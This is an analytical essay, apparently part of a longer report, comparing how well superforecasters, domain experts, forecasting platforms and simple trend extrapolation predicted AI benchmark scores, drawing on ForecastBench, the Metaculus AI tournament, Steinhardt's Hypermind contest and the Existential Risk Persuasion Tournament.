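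For their forecasts of January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues went from release date to Elo rating to score. One version used the same simple harness for every model, while the other also drew on the best published results:

| Benchmark | Subject | Simple harness | Best published harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 55% | 66% |
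| RE-Bench | AI research tasks | 0.73 | – |

The choice of harness changed the forecast by almost two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best one. The forecast based on the simple harness reached a score of 90% in January 2028, and the one based on the best harness reached it in March 2026.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, between the two forecasts and closer to the higher one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that even the higher forecast might be too low, since they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the reasoning era. The benchmark's ceiling may have been the bigger problem. Their S-curve levels off at 100%, but OpenAI later found faulty tests in at least 16% of the problems. A model could score much above 84% only if its fixes happened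 to satisfy those tests or it had seen the answers. A score a few points below 87% therefore doesn't show that AI progressed more slowly than the curve implied.

### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

None of this shows whether people who are good at extending a series are also good at questions that have no series. The best evidence comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, in which half the questions are of each kind. A program generates "dataset questions" by applying templates to series such as share prices, inflation and counts of protests. One such question is whether a figure will be higher on a given date than it is now. "Market questions" come from Metaculus, Manifold and other sites where people forecast or bet on events, such as whether somebody will set foot on Mars by 2030. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured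 Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the first kind as time-series forecasting and the second as judgemental forecasting.

In 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 of the questions to superforecasters, members of the public and AI models. Some of the models saw the current value of the series or the current market forecast. The Brier scores were:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions |
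|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| Public (median forecast) | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown current values | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 |

Superforecasters did best on both dataset and market questions, which suggests that some skill carries over between them. The public did worse than Claude on dataset questions but better on market questions, even when Claude could see the market's forecast. Part of this reversal may be chance, since the comparison included only 76 market forecasts.

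AI systems later caught up with superforecasters on the two kinds of question at different times. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, reported that superforecasters were ahead on market questions, with an adjusted Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July one system ranked above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test in some ways. AI systems are well suited to looking up data and working out how often something has happened, but market questions often require judgment about events without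 close precedents.

The market and dataset categories overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that a market question on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record is a dataset question "in market clothing". Dataset questions also differ from most AI trend questions, because many of the share prices and protest counts they cover have no steady trend. There are fewer independent dataset questions than the total suggests, because forecasters predict a single series at up to eight dates, and one shock can decide several of the answers. ForecastBench therefore gives only indirect evidence about who would forecast benchmark scores well.

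Market questions have no trend line, but copying the market price is an equally simple baseline. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared this baseline with the 527 ForecastBench entries that had enough resolved market questions. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and, after a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because the scoring uses a price ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. But ForecastBench's own basic models would have done better by copying even the older price. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index when they saw that price, and copying it would have scored 70.9. On this scale, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

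The superforecasters came close to passing. On 57 resolved market questions, their Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100, a skill of 17%. This result would be statistically significant on its own, though the sample is small and comes from a single round. A question with no data series can still show little about forecasters' skill, because they can do well by copying an accurate market price if one is available.

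### A straight line about forecasting

ForecastBench also produced an unusually clear test of extrapolation. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, extended straight lines through the best AI systems' scores to estimate when they would match superforecasters:

| Questions | Forecast date | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
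| Dataset | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | An AI system first ranked higher in late June 2026 |
| All | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026 |

All three forecasts were accurate to within a few months, but their intervals were so wide that the outcomes were likely to fall inside them. The market forecast was right partly for the wrong reason, because its trend line ran through scores from models that copied the prices they were shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so its score improved partly for reasons other than better forecasting. "Statistically indistinguishable" is also an easier standard to meet than an equal score.

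Good Judgment rejects the claim that AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and worked mostly alone. The comparison with current AI systems relies on a statistical adjustment, because the two groups answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new round with superforecasters. So far, extrapolating the straight line has correctly predicted the leaderboard result, but that result may not mean that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters.

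### Are trend questions worth asking?

Good Judgment argues that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, since meteorological models already do that. The same applies to many questions about AI benchmarks. An engineer who expects AI to automate most office work by 2030 and an economist who expects it to have little effect outside programming could both look at METR's data and forecast 37 hours. Whoever chose the better window of data to fit would score higher, and the result wouldn't help settle their disagreement.

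FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting tools, made a set of questions and says that very few of them can be answered adequately by extending a historical trend. It says they require forecasters to weigh conflicting evidence and anticipate how institutions will behave. This is FutureSearch's description of its own questions. One could check it by extending the past trend for each question that has usable historical data and seeing how accurate the resulting forecasts are.

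Trend questions are also a poor way to rank forecasters when the trend changes. Suppose that in June 2024 one person had extended the old pace of Epoch's index and predicted 148 for September 2026, while another had used slightly different data and predicted 152. The second would have been four points closer to 167 without having foreseen the change. A third person who expected reasoning models to speed up progress and predicted 165 would have stood out clearly. But a forecaster who always predicts a speed-up would have scored just as well, and only their written reasons, or several such questions, could tell the two apart.

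Extending a trend line is harder to improve on than it sounds, and even a knowledgeable person can do worse. Before Bastani and colleagues published their forecast, the statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two years. Extending the trend line gave about one year. Cowen's estimate was as good as the line's, but Silver's was far too long if the leaderboard is even roughly right. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how people generally compare with simple rules.

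Some people who know the trend well still forecast less than it implies, or regret how cautious they were. An employee of METR wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* a month after making forecasts for 2026, because the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative. According to the post, the long-run trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. A question with an obvious trend at least makes forecasters notice what the trend implies and explain why if they go lower.

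A clear trend also makes a surprise easier to recognise. At the old pace of 8 points a year, Epoch's index would have stood at about 134 in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI now puts o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. The gap of nearly nine points is more than a year's progress at the old pace and much larger than the uncertainty in o1's score. By contrast, if a one-off event happens after forecasters gave it a 10% chance, nobody can tell whether they were wrong. The surprise on the index shows fairly clearly that the pace had changed, but not why.

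A trend question can sometimes test a causal theory, if the theory predicts a change in the trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute and can no longer grow so much faster than the total. Extrapolating the current trend gives a different forecast, so the result would be evidence for or against the theory. If growth stayed at tenfold a year well after reinforcement learning had reached that share, that would count against it. The test also needs a second question about spending, because a slowdown with another cause would look the same on METR's chart.

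### Easy, uninformative or badly measured

Critics of trend questions often conflate three claims: that the question is easy, that the answer is uninformative, and that the benchmark measures capability poorly. Each can be true when the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Whether a question is easy depends on how large the forecast errors are. METR's time horizon is one of the purest trend questions, yet forecasts for one year ahead range from 19 to 92 hours. Extrapolating the trend may be the best anyone can do, but it still isn't accurate. Questions can also be easy without a trend, like the one about whether investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion.

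An answer is uninformative if people with different beliefs about something important all expected it. This can happen with or without a trend, and people who all extrapolate a trend can still expect different results. If one person expects time horizons to keep doubling every 89 days and another expects a return to doubling every 196 days, a reliable measurement near 92 hours would be strong evidence for the first, and one near 19 hours would be strong evidence for the second. The result would also matter beyond METR's tasks, because *METR Time Horizons* treats the current pace as suggesting that AGI is about three years away. Judging a question's diagnostic value, meaning which answers would change people's minds in this way, before the result is known is a larger problem.

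A smooth trend in scores doesn't show whether a benchmark is a good test. Scores on SWE-bench Verified could rise steadily and predictably despite its faulty tests and leaked solutions. Conversely, Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems may measure mathematical ability unusually well, but forecasters have very little trend to extend because nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are.

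## What did the first AI forecasting tournaments, from 2019 to 2023, find?

Open Philanthropy paid for two early contests on AI progress. One ran on Metaculus and covered benchmarks, hardware, research papers and the economy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran the other on the forecasting platform Hypermind, and it was mostly about benchmark scores. In both, forecasters mainly predicted the future values of numbers that people already tracked, so the results can show how forecasters did when they had at least the start of a data series.

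### Metaculus's 111 questions

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus tournament in 2019. Its questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and fell into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The best score on a machine-learning benchmark |
| Compute | The best performance per dollar of a GPU (the type of chip used to train AI), or the total power of the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers |
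| Papers | The number of preprints in some branch of machine learning by a given date |
| Economy | The market value of certain technology companies, or the weight of IT in the S&P 500 share index |

Entrants had to answer every question to qualify for a prize. But Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* explains that questions resolving after the prizes were awarded, usually those more than two years ahead, didn't affect rankings. Entrants therefore had little reason to spend time on these long-range questions, which Metaculus thought might be the most important in the tournament. Metaculus also planned a separate $6,500 prize, shared by five authors, for written analyses of AI's long-term future.

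By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the "Metaculus prediction" at the close of each of these questions. This prediction aggregates individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and pushing the result towards greater confidence.

### Where the outcomes fell

Each forecast was a full probability distribution, so Prieto could see where the true value fell in it. Suppose forecasters gave a 90% probability to a benchmark score of 70% or lower, and the actual score was 70%. The outcome is then at the 90th percentile of the forecast, which means progress was faster than they expected. For questions where a lower number meant faster progress, he reversed the scale.

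One outcome proves little, but over many questions the percentiles where outcomes fall in the forecasts should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they bunch near the top, forecasters have underestimated progress.

Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions together, but there were differences between categories. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though this could be due to chance.

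Pooling the categories had hidden errors in opposite directions. For example, if every benchmark outcome fell in the upper half of its forecast, an equal number of other outcomes fell in the lower half, and each group was spread evenly over its half, the pooled percentiles would be even although both groups of forecasts were biased.

Prieto considered the explanation that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but had doubts because some of the other measures may have had little to do with AI. The TOP500 supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no GPUs. The number of preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Prieto later commented that the largest forecasting errors on compute came from jumps in GPU prices, probably because of supply problems after the pandemic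 and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

Someone who perfectly foresaw the next three years of AI research could still have got all of these questions wrong. The tournament therefore can't show whether forecasters overestimated AI's effects outside benchmarks. Testing that would have required measures such as how many companies used AI for a given job. Results should also have been separated by category from the start, because a supercomputer ranking and a language benchmark measure different things and shouldn't be combined into a single verdict on "AI progress".

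The misses were often large. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If forecasts are well calibrated, four times as many outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress until then, but he expected forecasters to learn from it. They may have learned, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a later survey were mostly close to the outcomes.

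### Better than chance

Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score that, unlike the version described earlier, is better when it is higher:

score = log₂(probability density at the true value ÷ density of an even spread)

A forecast scores zero if it does only as well as an even spread, which treats every value in the question's permitted range as equally likely. Each extra point means twice as much probability density at the true value. The tournament's average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. If both figures use base 2, the tournament's forecasters typically put about 1.6 times as much density on the true value as an even spread would, compared with 4.5 times for the whole site. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero.

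Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, replied that 70% is a better result than it seems. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread over the eleven possible totals only when the sum is between 5 and 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. He also pointed out that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for Metaculus, so comparing scores at closing time put them at an unfair disadvantage.

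The comparison also depends on the range the question writer chose. Doubling the range without changing the forecast adds one point to the score, so part of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 could come from narrower ranges. More importantly, an even spread is a very weak baseline, because anyone who knows last year's best score on a benchmark can rule out most of the range. The scores therefore don't show whether Metaculus did better than a trend line, or even than "no change".

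Forecasts were about equally accurate whether questions resolved soon after closing or around two years later. Accuracy also didn't visibly improve with more forecasters, though every question had at least 25. An earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, with a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, scored much better, averaging 1.766, but on only 11 questions.

### Why other studies of Metaculus disagreed

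Three other analyses covered AI questions from the whole site, and they seem to give different verdicts:

| Analysis | Yes-or-no questions | Forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon, 2021 | 41 | Community median, a quarter of the way through the question's life | 0.203 |
| *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, March 2023 | 33 | Community median, averaged over the question's life | 0.230 |
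| Metaculus, 2023 | 64 | Community median, averaged over the question's life | 0.207 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 64 | Metaculus prediction, averaged over the question's life | 0.182 |

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. They expected about 17 or 18 of the 41 developments to happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have had only a 2.5% chance. Dillon called the evidence weak because the questions probably weren't independent, since one slow year for AI could affect many of them.

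On Dillon's 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, so the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. But the forecasters' ranges were much too narrow. Only two outcomes fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent and the forecasters well calibrated, two or fewer would fall there about 0.2% of the time. Both outcomes inside the range were counts of papers, which Dillon thought were easier to extrapolate.

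Dillon also found that questions asking for a date can make progress look surprisingly fast if only resolved questions are counted, because questions about late events are still open. Of 41 such questions, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. When Dillon included the open questions, he found that forecasters had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two of the five had happened.

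In 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* concluded that the community's forecasts on AI were close to random. Metaculus's track-record page gave them a Brier score of 0.237, while answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Always answering 36.5%, the share of developments in that sample that happened, would have scored slightly better than the community, at 0.232, though nobody could have known that share in advance.

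Metaculus replied that this analysis had used only one of the site's labels for AI questions. Using four labels gave 64 yes-or-no questions, on which the community scored 0.207. That is 17% better than the score from always answering 50%, and the Metaculus prediction's score was 27% better. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which the community's probabilities were exactly right. The community's score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the probabilities were near 50%.

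On 88 numerical questions, the community had 44% less error than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible values. Error here is the average of the Brier scores for every possible question of the form "will the value be below x?". The Metaculus prediction did slightly worse than the community median. Mühlbacher, who also worked on this analysis, explained that the community was already overconfident on the worst-scoring questions, so the Metaculus prediction added to the error by making the community's forecasts more confident.

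The analyses therefore differ mainly in which questions they counted, when they took the forecast, and whether they measured accuracy or direction. Metaculus had an interest in the result, but its larger sample is a good reason to prefer its figures. None of the three analyses tested the forecasts against past trends.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In Steinhardt's contest, which opened in August 2021, forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The other two tested how well a system could recognize actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it. According to *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022), the prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, with higher payouts for the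 later dates.

A model didn't have to be public to count, as long as its developer reported the score in a paper or through an official channel. For MATH, developers could train a model in any way that didn't use the test problems, and Steinhardt would decide unclear cases. Hypermind's forecasters could update their answers in the second year:

| Benchmark and date | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
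|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| MATH, June 2023 | July 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 5.5 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2023 | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points too low |

In the first year, both outcomes were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) writes that the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were more accurate. Video recognition improved slightly more than they expected, and resistance to altered images improved slightly less.

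The size of the MATH error depended on a single paper. Google's Minerva model raised the best published score from about 7% to 50.3%, and Cotra notes that the paper came out one day before the deadline. If it had appeared a few days later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain why the forecasts for later years were also too low. In 2021, the medians for June 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 21%, 31% and 52%. The actual score had passed all three by June 2023, and it reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

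Better pay and a better website would probably not have prevented the surprise. The average payout was only about $20 per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be in some cases. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score without those limits. The score in June 2022 was already at around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

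### Did the second round go better?

Hypermind's forecasters did much better on MATH in the second year, partly because they now knew about Minerva, and the outcome was within their range. The MMLU outcome was again far outside their range, and this mistake was easier to avoid. Steinhardt pointed out in July 2022 that Minerva was much better than the record-holder, Chinchilla, on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects. Combining the two models' strengths would give 74.2%, already above Hypermind's median forecast for a year later.

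Steinhardt also published his own forecasts that month. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. He ranked Hypermind last, behind even the groups in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, although that tournament hadn't asked about 2023. Two outcomes are weak evidence about who forecasts benchmarks best.

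The resolution rules also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. The paper that set the MATH record in 2023 included another method that added about 10 points, but that result didn't count because the method used forbidden training data. If it had counted, Hypermind's median would have been about 15 points too low instead of 5.5. Some people also knew an answer in advance. One forecaster commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

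### Would a trend line have done better?

In 2021, MATH had hardly any trend to extend. The best score was 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had found that scores rose only slowly as models got larger. They expected substantial progress to require better methods as well as bigger models. Minerva did use other methods, including extra training on technical writing and a vote among many attempted solutions, but these methods arrived much sooner than the forecasters expected. A forecast of no change would have missed Minerva's score by 43 points, while Hypermind's forecast missed it by 38.

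For MMLU, whether a straight-line extrapolation is more accurate than Hypermind's forecast depends on which GPT-3 score it uses. Hypermind forecast 57.1% for June 2022, and the outcome was 67.5%. GPT-2, from February 2019, scored 32.4%. GPT-3, from July 2020, scored 43.9% after seeing a few examples and 53.9% after further training. A line from GPT-2's score through GPT-3's lower score gives about 60% for June 2022, slightly closer to the outcome than Hypermind's forecast. A line through the higher score gives about 83%, which is further from the outcome than Hypermind's forecast.

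By 2022 there was more data, and Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, recorded his extrapolations before the outcomes were known. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month and MMLU scores by about 1.2. He had also seen that scores on other benchmarks often jump at first and then rise more slowly, so he guessed that MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace and MMLU at 75%. Extending each from the best score at the time gives:

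| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% | 19.1 points |
| Trend continues at full pace | 85.1% | 81.9% | 10.0 points |
| Trend continues at Steinhardt's slower pace | 71% | 78.3% | 4.8 points |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% | 9.7 points |
| Steinhardt's own median | 73% | 82% | 3.9 points |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% | – |

The full-pace trend did about as well as Hypermind overall, but the trend was much too high on MATH and Hypermind was much too low on MMLU. Slowing the trend halved the average error, but only because the error on MATH fell from 15.5 points to 1.4. On MMLU, the error rose from 4.5 points to 8.1. Steinhardt chose the slowdown by judgment rather than by a fixed rule, and someone who had chosen 30% instead of 60% for MATH would have forecast about 61%, which is worse than Hypermind's median.

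## Can experts and superforecasters beat a simple extrapolation?

Steinhardt's two benchmarks are too few to show whether people generally forecast better than simple rules do. The question predates AI forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and compared them with crude rules, such as predicting no change or extending the recent trend. On average, the experts did no better than the rules. Later, 86 teams of social scientists forecast trends in their own field, such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, for a year. On average, they were no more accurate than historical averages or straight-line extrapolations.

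The subject affects how hard a rule is to beat. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) went back to Tetlock's data to find topics on which long-range forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. It chose national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, because these change rarely and for known reasons. But predicting "no change" is also nearly always right on these topics, so a forecaster can be very accurate and still improve little on that rule.

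### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test that includes AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with many nearer-term developments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts swap the two numbers.

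The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and in the final stage everyone could revise their forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It used reciprocal scoring for questions about outcomes too far in the future to check.

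Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The institute counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59, probably because many questions asked about several dates. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The experts were an unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report showing that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. Hadshar reports that only nine of the AI specialists among the experts forecast the date of advanced AI, and only five answered a question about when AGI would exist.

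### Four AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concern the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asks when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

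| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would be very unlikely. Well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% on this measure, because half of all outcomes should land above their medians. Both groups' forecasts were therefore too low on all three benchmarks, and the superforecasters' were much further off.

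Their early forecasts for MATH were even lower. At the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the 50.3% that Google's Minerva had already reached. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* attributes this to the superforecasters missing the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran short of time. They later raised their forecasts, but the final ones were still too low. The failed forecasts in Steinhardt's contest had been cited in one written argument as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

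Some of this was visible a year later. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. Both figures would have been 5% if they had agreed with the superforecasters. They gave a 15% chance for MATH and a 30% chance for MMLU of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile.

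The experts erred partly because their range was too narrow. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. That small difference cut the chance of a score above the range from 15% to 7%. Steinhardt thought his range was wider because he had practised calibration more.

He was surprised that the experts had beaten the superforecasters, because hallway conversations a year earlier had given him the impression that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggests that experts who volunteer formal forecasts may be better than their colleagues, or that people think harder when they have to write down numbers and might win money. If effort is the reason, an expert's casual remark about AI progress is much less reliable than the same person's tournament forecast.

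### The result across all 38 questions

Although the superforecasters did poorly on AI, the institute found that their overall accuracy was nearly identical to that of experts answering questions in their own fields. Across all the tournament's groups, the gap between the most and least accurate was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

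Both groups far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants still did not beat either naive baseline, "no change" or "the recent trend continues". Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to roughly the 84th percentile. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat "no change" and no evidence that they beat "the recent trend continues".

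Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, and a forecast of "no change" is extremely hard to beat on such questions. If an event has a true chance of 2%, a forecaster who says 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. The no-change rule, which assigns 0%, has an expected score of 0.0200, and a forecaster who says 5% does worse than the rule, with 0.0205. In practice the rule often looks even better, because there is a 67% chance that none of 20 independent events of this kind will happen, in which case the rule gets a perfect score of zero. The rule is still useless for deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, because it treats every disaster as impossible.

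Other questions were about quantities that change slowly and can be predicted well from last year's figure or growth. For these, the institute's finding is probably a fair test of the forecasters. They had the data and could have used the rule, but departing from it didn't make their forecasts more accurate on average.

### The rules on AI alone

The institute's summary gives the accuracy of the two rules for all subjects together. The rules must have differed sharply on AI, at least on the benchmarks, because "no change" meant predicting that scores would stay at about 50% on MATH and 67% on MMLU.

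A rough reconstruction is possible from the monthly rates that Steinhardt published in July 2022, which participants could have read before the tournament closed. Extending them for two years from June 2022 gives:

| Forecast for June 2024 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend continues at full pace | 100% (the line gives 120%) | 96% |
| Trend continues at Steinhardt's slower pace | 92% | 89% |

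MMLU had already reached 86.4% by June 2023, and MATH reached 94.8% by January 2025. A forecast of no change was far too low on both benchmarks, and both versions of the trend were much closer. On MATH, the trend also gave a higher figure than the AI experts' median of 80%. That median may have been less wrong than it looks, because some of the progress could have come after the question's deadline.

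The evidence is too weak to conclude that a trend line solves the problem. Nearly all of the slope for MATH came from Minerva, so a rule that used data up to May 2022 would have predicted very little progress. Steinhardt guessed the slower pace himself, and the institute may have built its trend rule quite differently. Still, the reconstruction makes it likely that the forecasters did poorly on MATH because they were too cautious after seeing the score rise by more than 40 points, and assumed that the next two years would bring much less progress.

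The Olympiad question is different because there was no series of past medals to extrapolate. A "no change" forecast meant no gold, which was wrong. Extrapolating a trend would have required another measure of mathematical ability and a guess about what level wins gold. The AI experts gave gold an 8.6% chance, which was a poor forecast but better than the 0% that "no change" implies.

### Equal accuracy with unequal AI forecasts

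The four AI questions make up about a tenth of the 38. If the superforecasters had been one standard deviation worse on each of them and equal on the other 34, their average would have fallen by only 0.11 standard deviations. An advantage of 0.12 standard deviations on those 34 would have cancelled the difference.

Climate technology shows where such an advantage could have come from. Both groups were too optimistic about it, but the experts more so:

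| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen and carbon capture. The superforecasters' scepticism had the opposite effect. Averaging over both fields hides this, much as pooling the results of the Metaculus tournament hid errors in opposite directions.

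The pooled result is therefore a poor guide to whom to ask about AI. It supports only the claim that neither group has a general advantage on near-term questions about global risks. Taking the median may also help less on AI questions, because a median removes errors that differ from person to person, and most people were wrong in the same direction on the AI benchmarks.

### How much four related questions can prove

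The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on the AI questions. How strongly this counts against them depends on whether the four outcomes were independent surprises or effectively the same one.

One standard check is to multiply the four probabilities and calculate how often a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product that small. If the questions were independent, the chance would be about 0.8% for the superforecasters' product and 13% for the experts'. On that assumption, the superforecasters were almost certainly too pessimistic about AI progress, while the experts may just have been unlucky.

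But the questions weren't independent. MATH and the Olympiad both test competition mathematics, and a general improvement in language models would raise the scores on all four. If the results had been perfectly correlated, they would count as a single surprise to which the superforecasters gave roughly a 10% chance, and good forecasters often have surprises of that size. The four results were probably closer to one surprise than to four.

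The same reasoning applies to the comparison between the groups. On each question, the experts gave the outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, but it would favour that view by only about 3 to 1 if a single shared surprise explained all four outcomes. In that case, someone who initially thought the superforecasters were twice as likely to be right should now lean only slightly towards the experts.

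Even the 3 to 1 ratio may reflect the views of a few individuals more than AI expertise. If the benchmark questions had as few AI experts answering them as the questions about advanced AI did, one or two optimists could have raised the group's probabilities a good deal. People with strong views about AI's potential may also have been more likely to join and to stay to the end.

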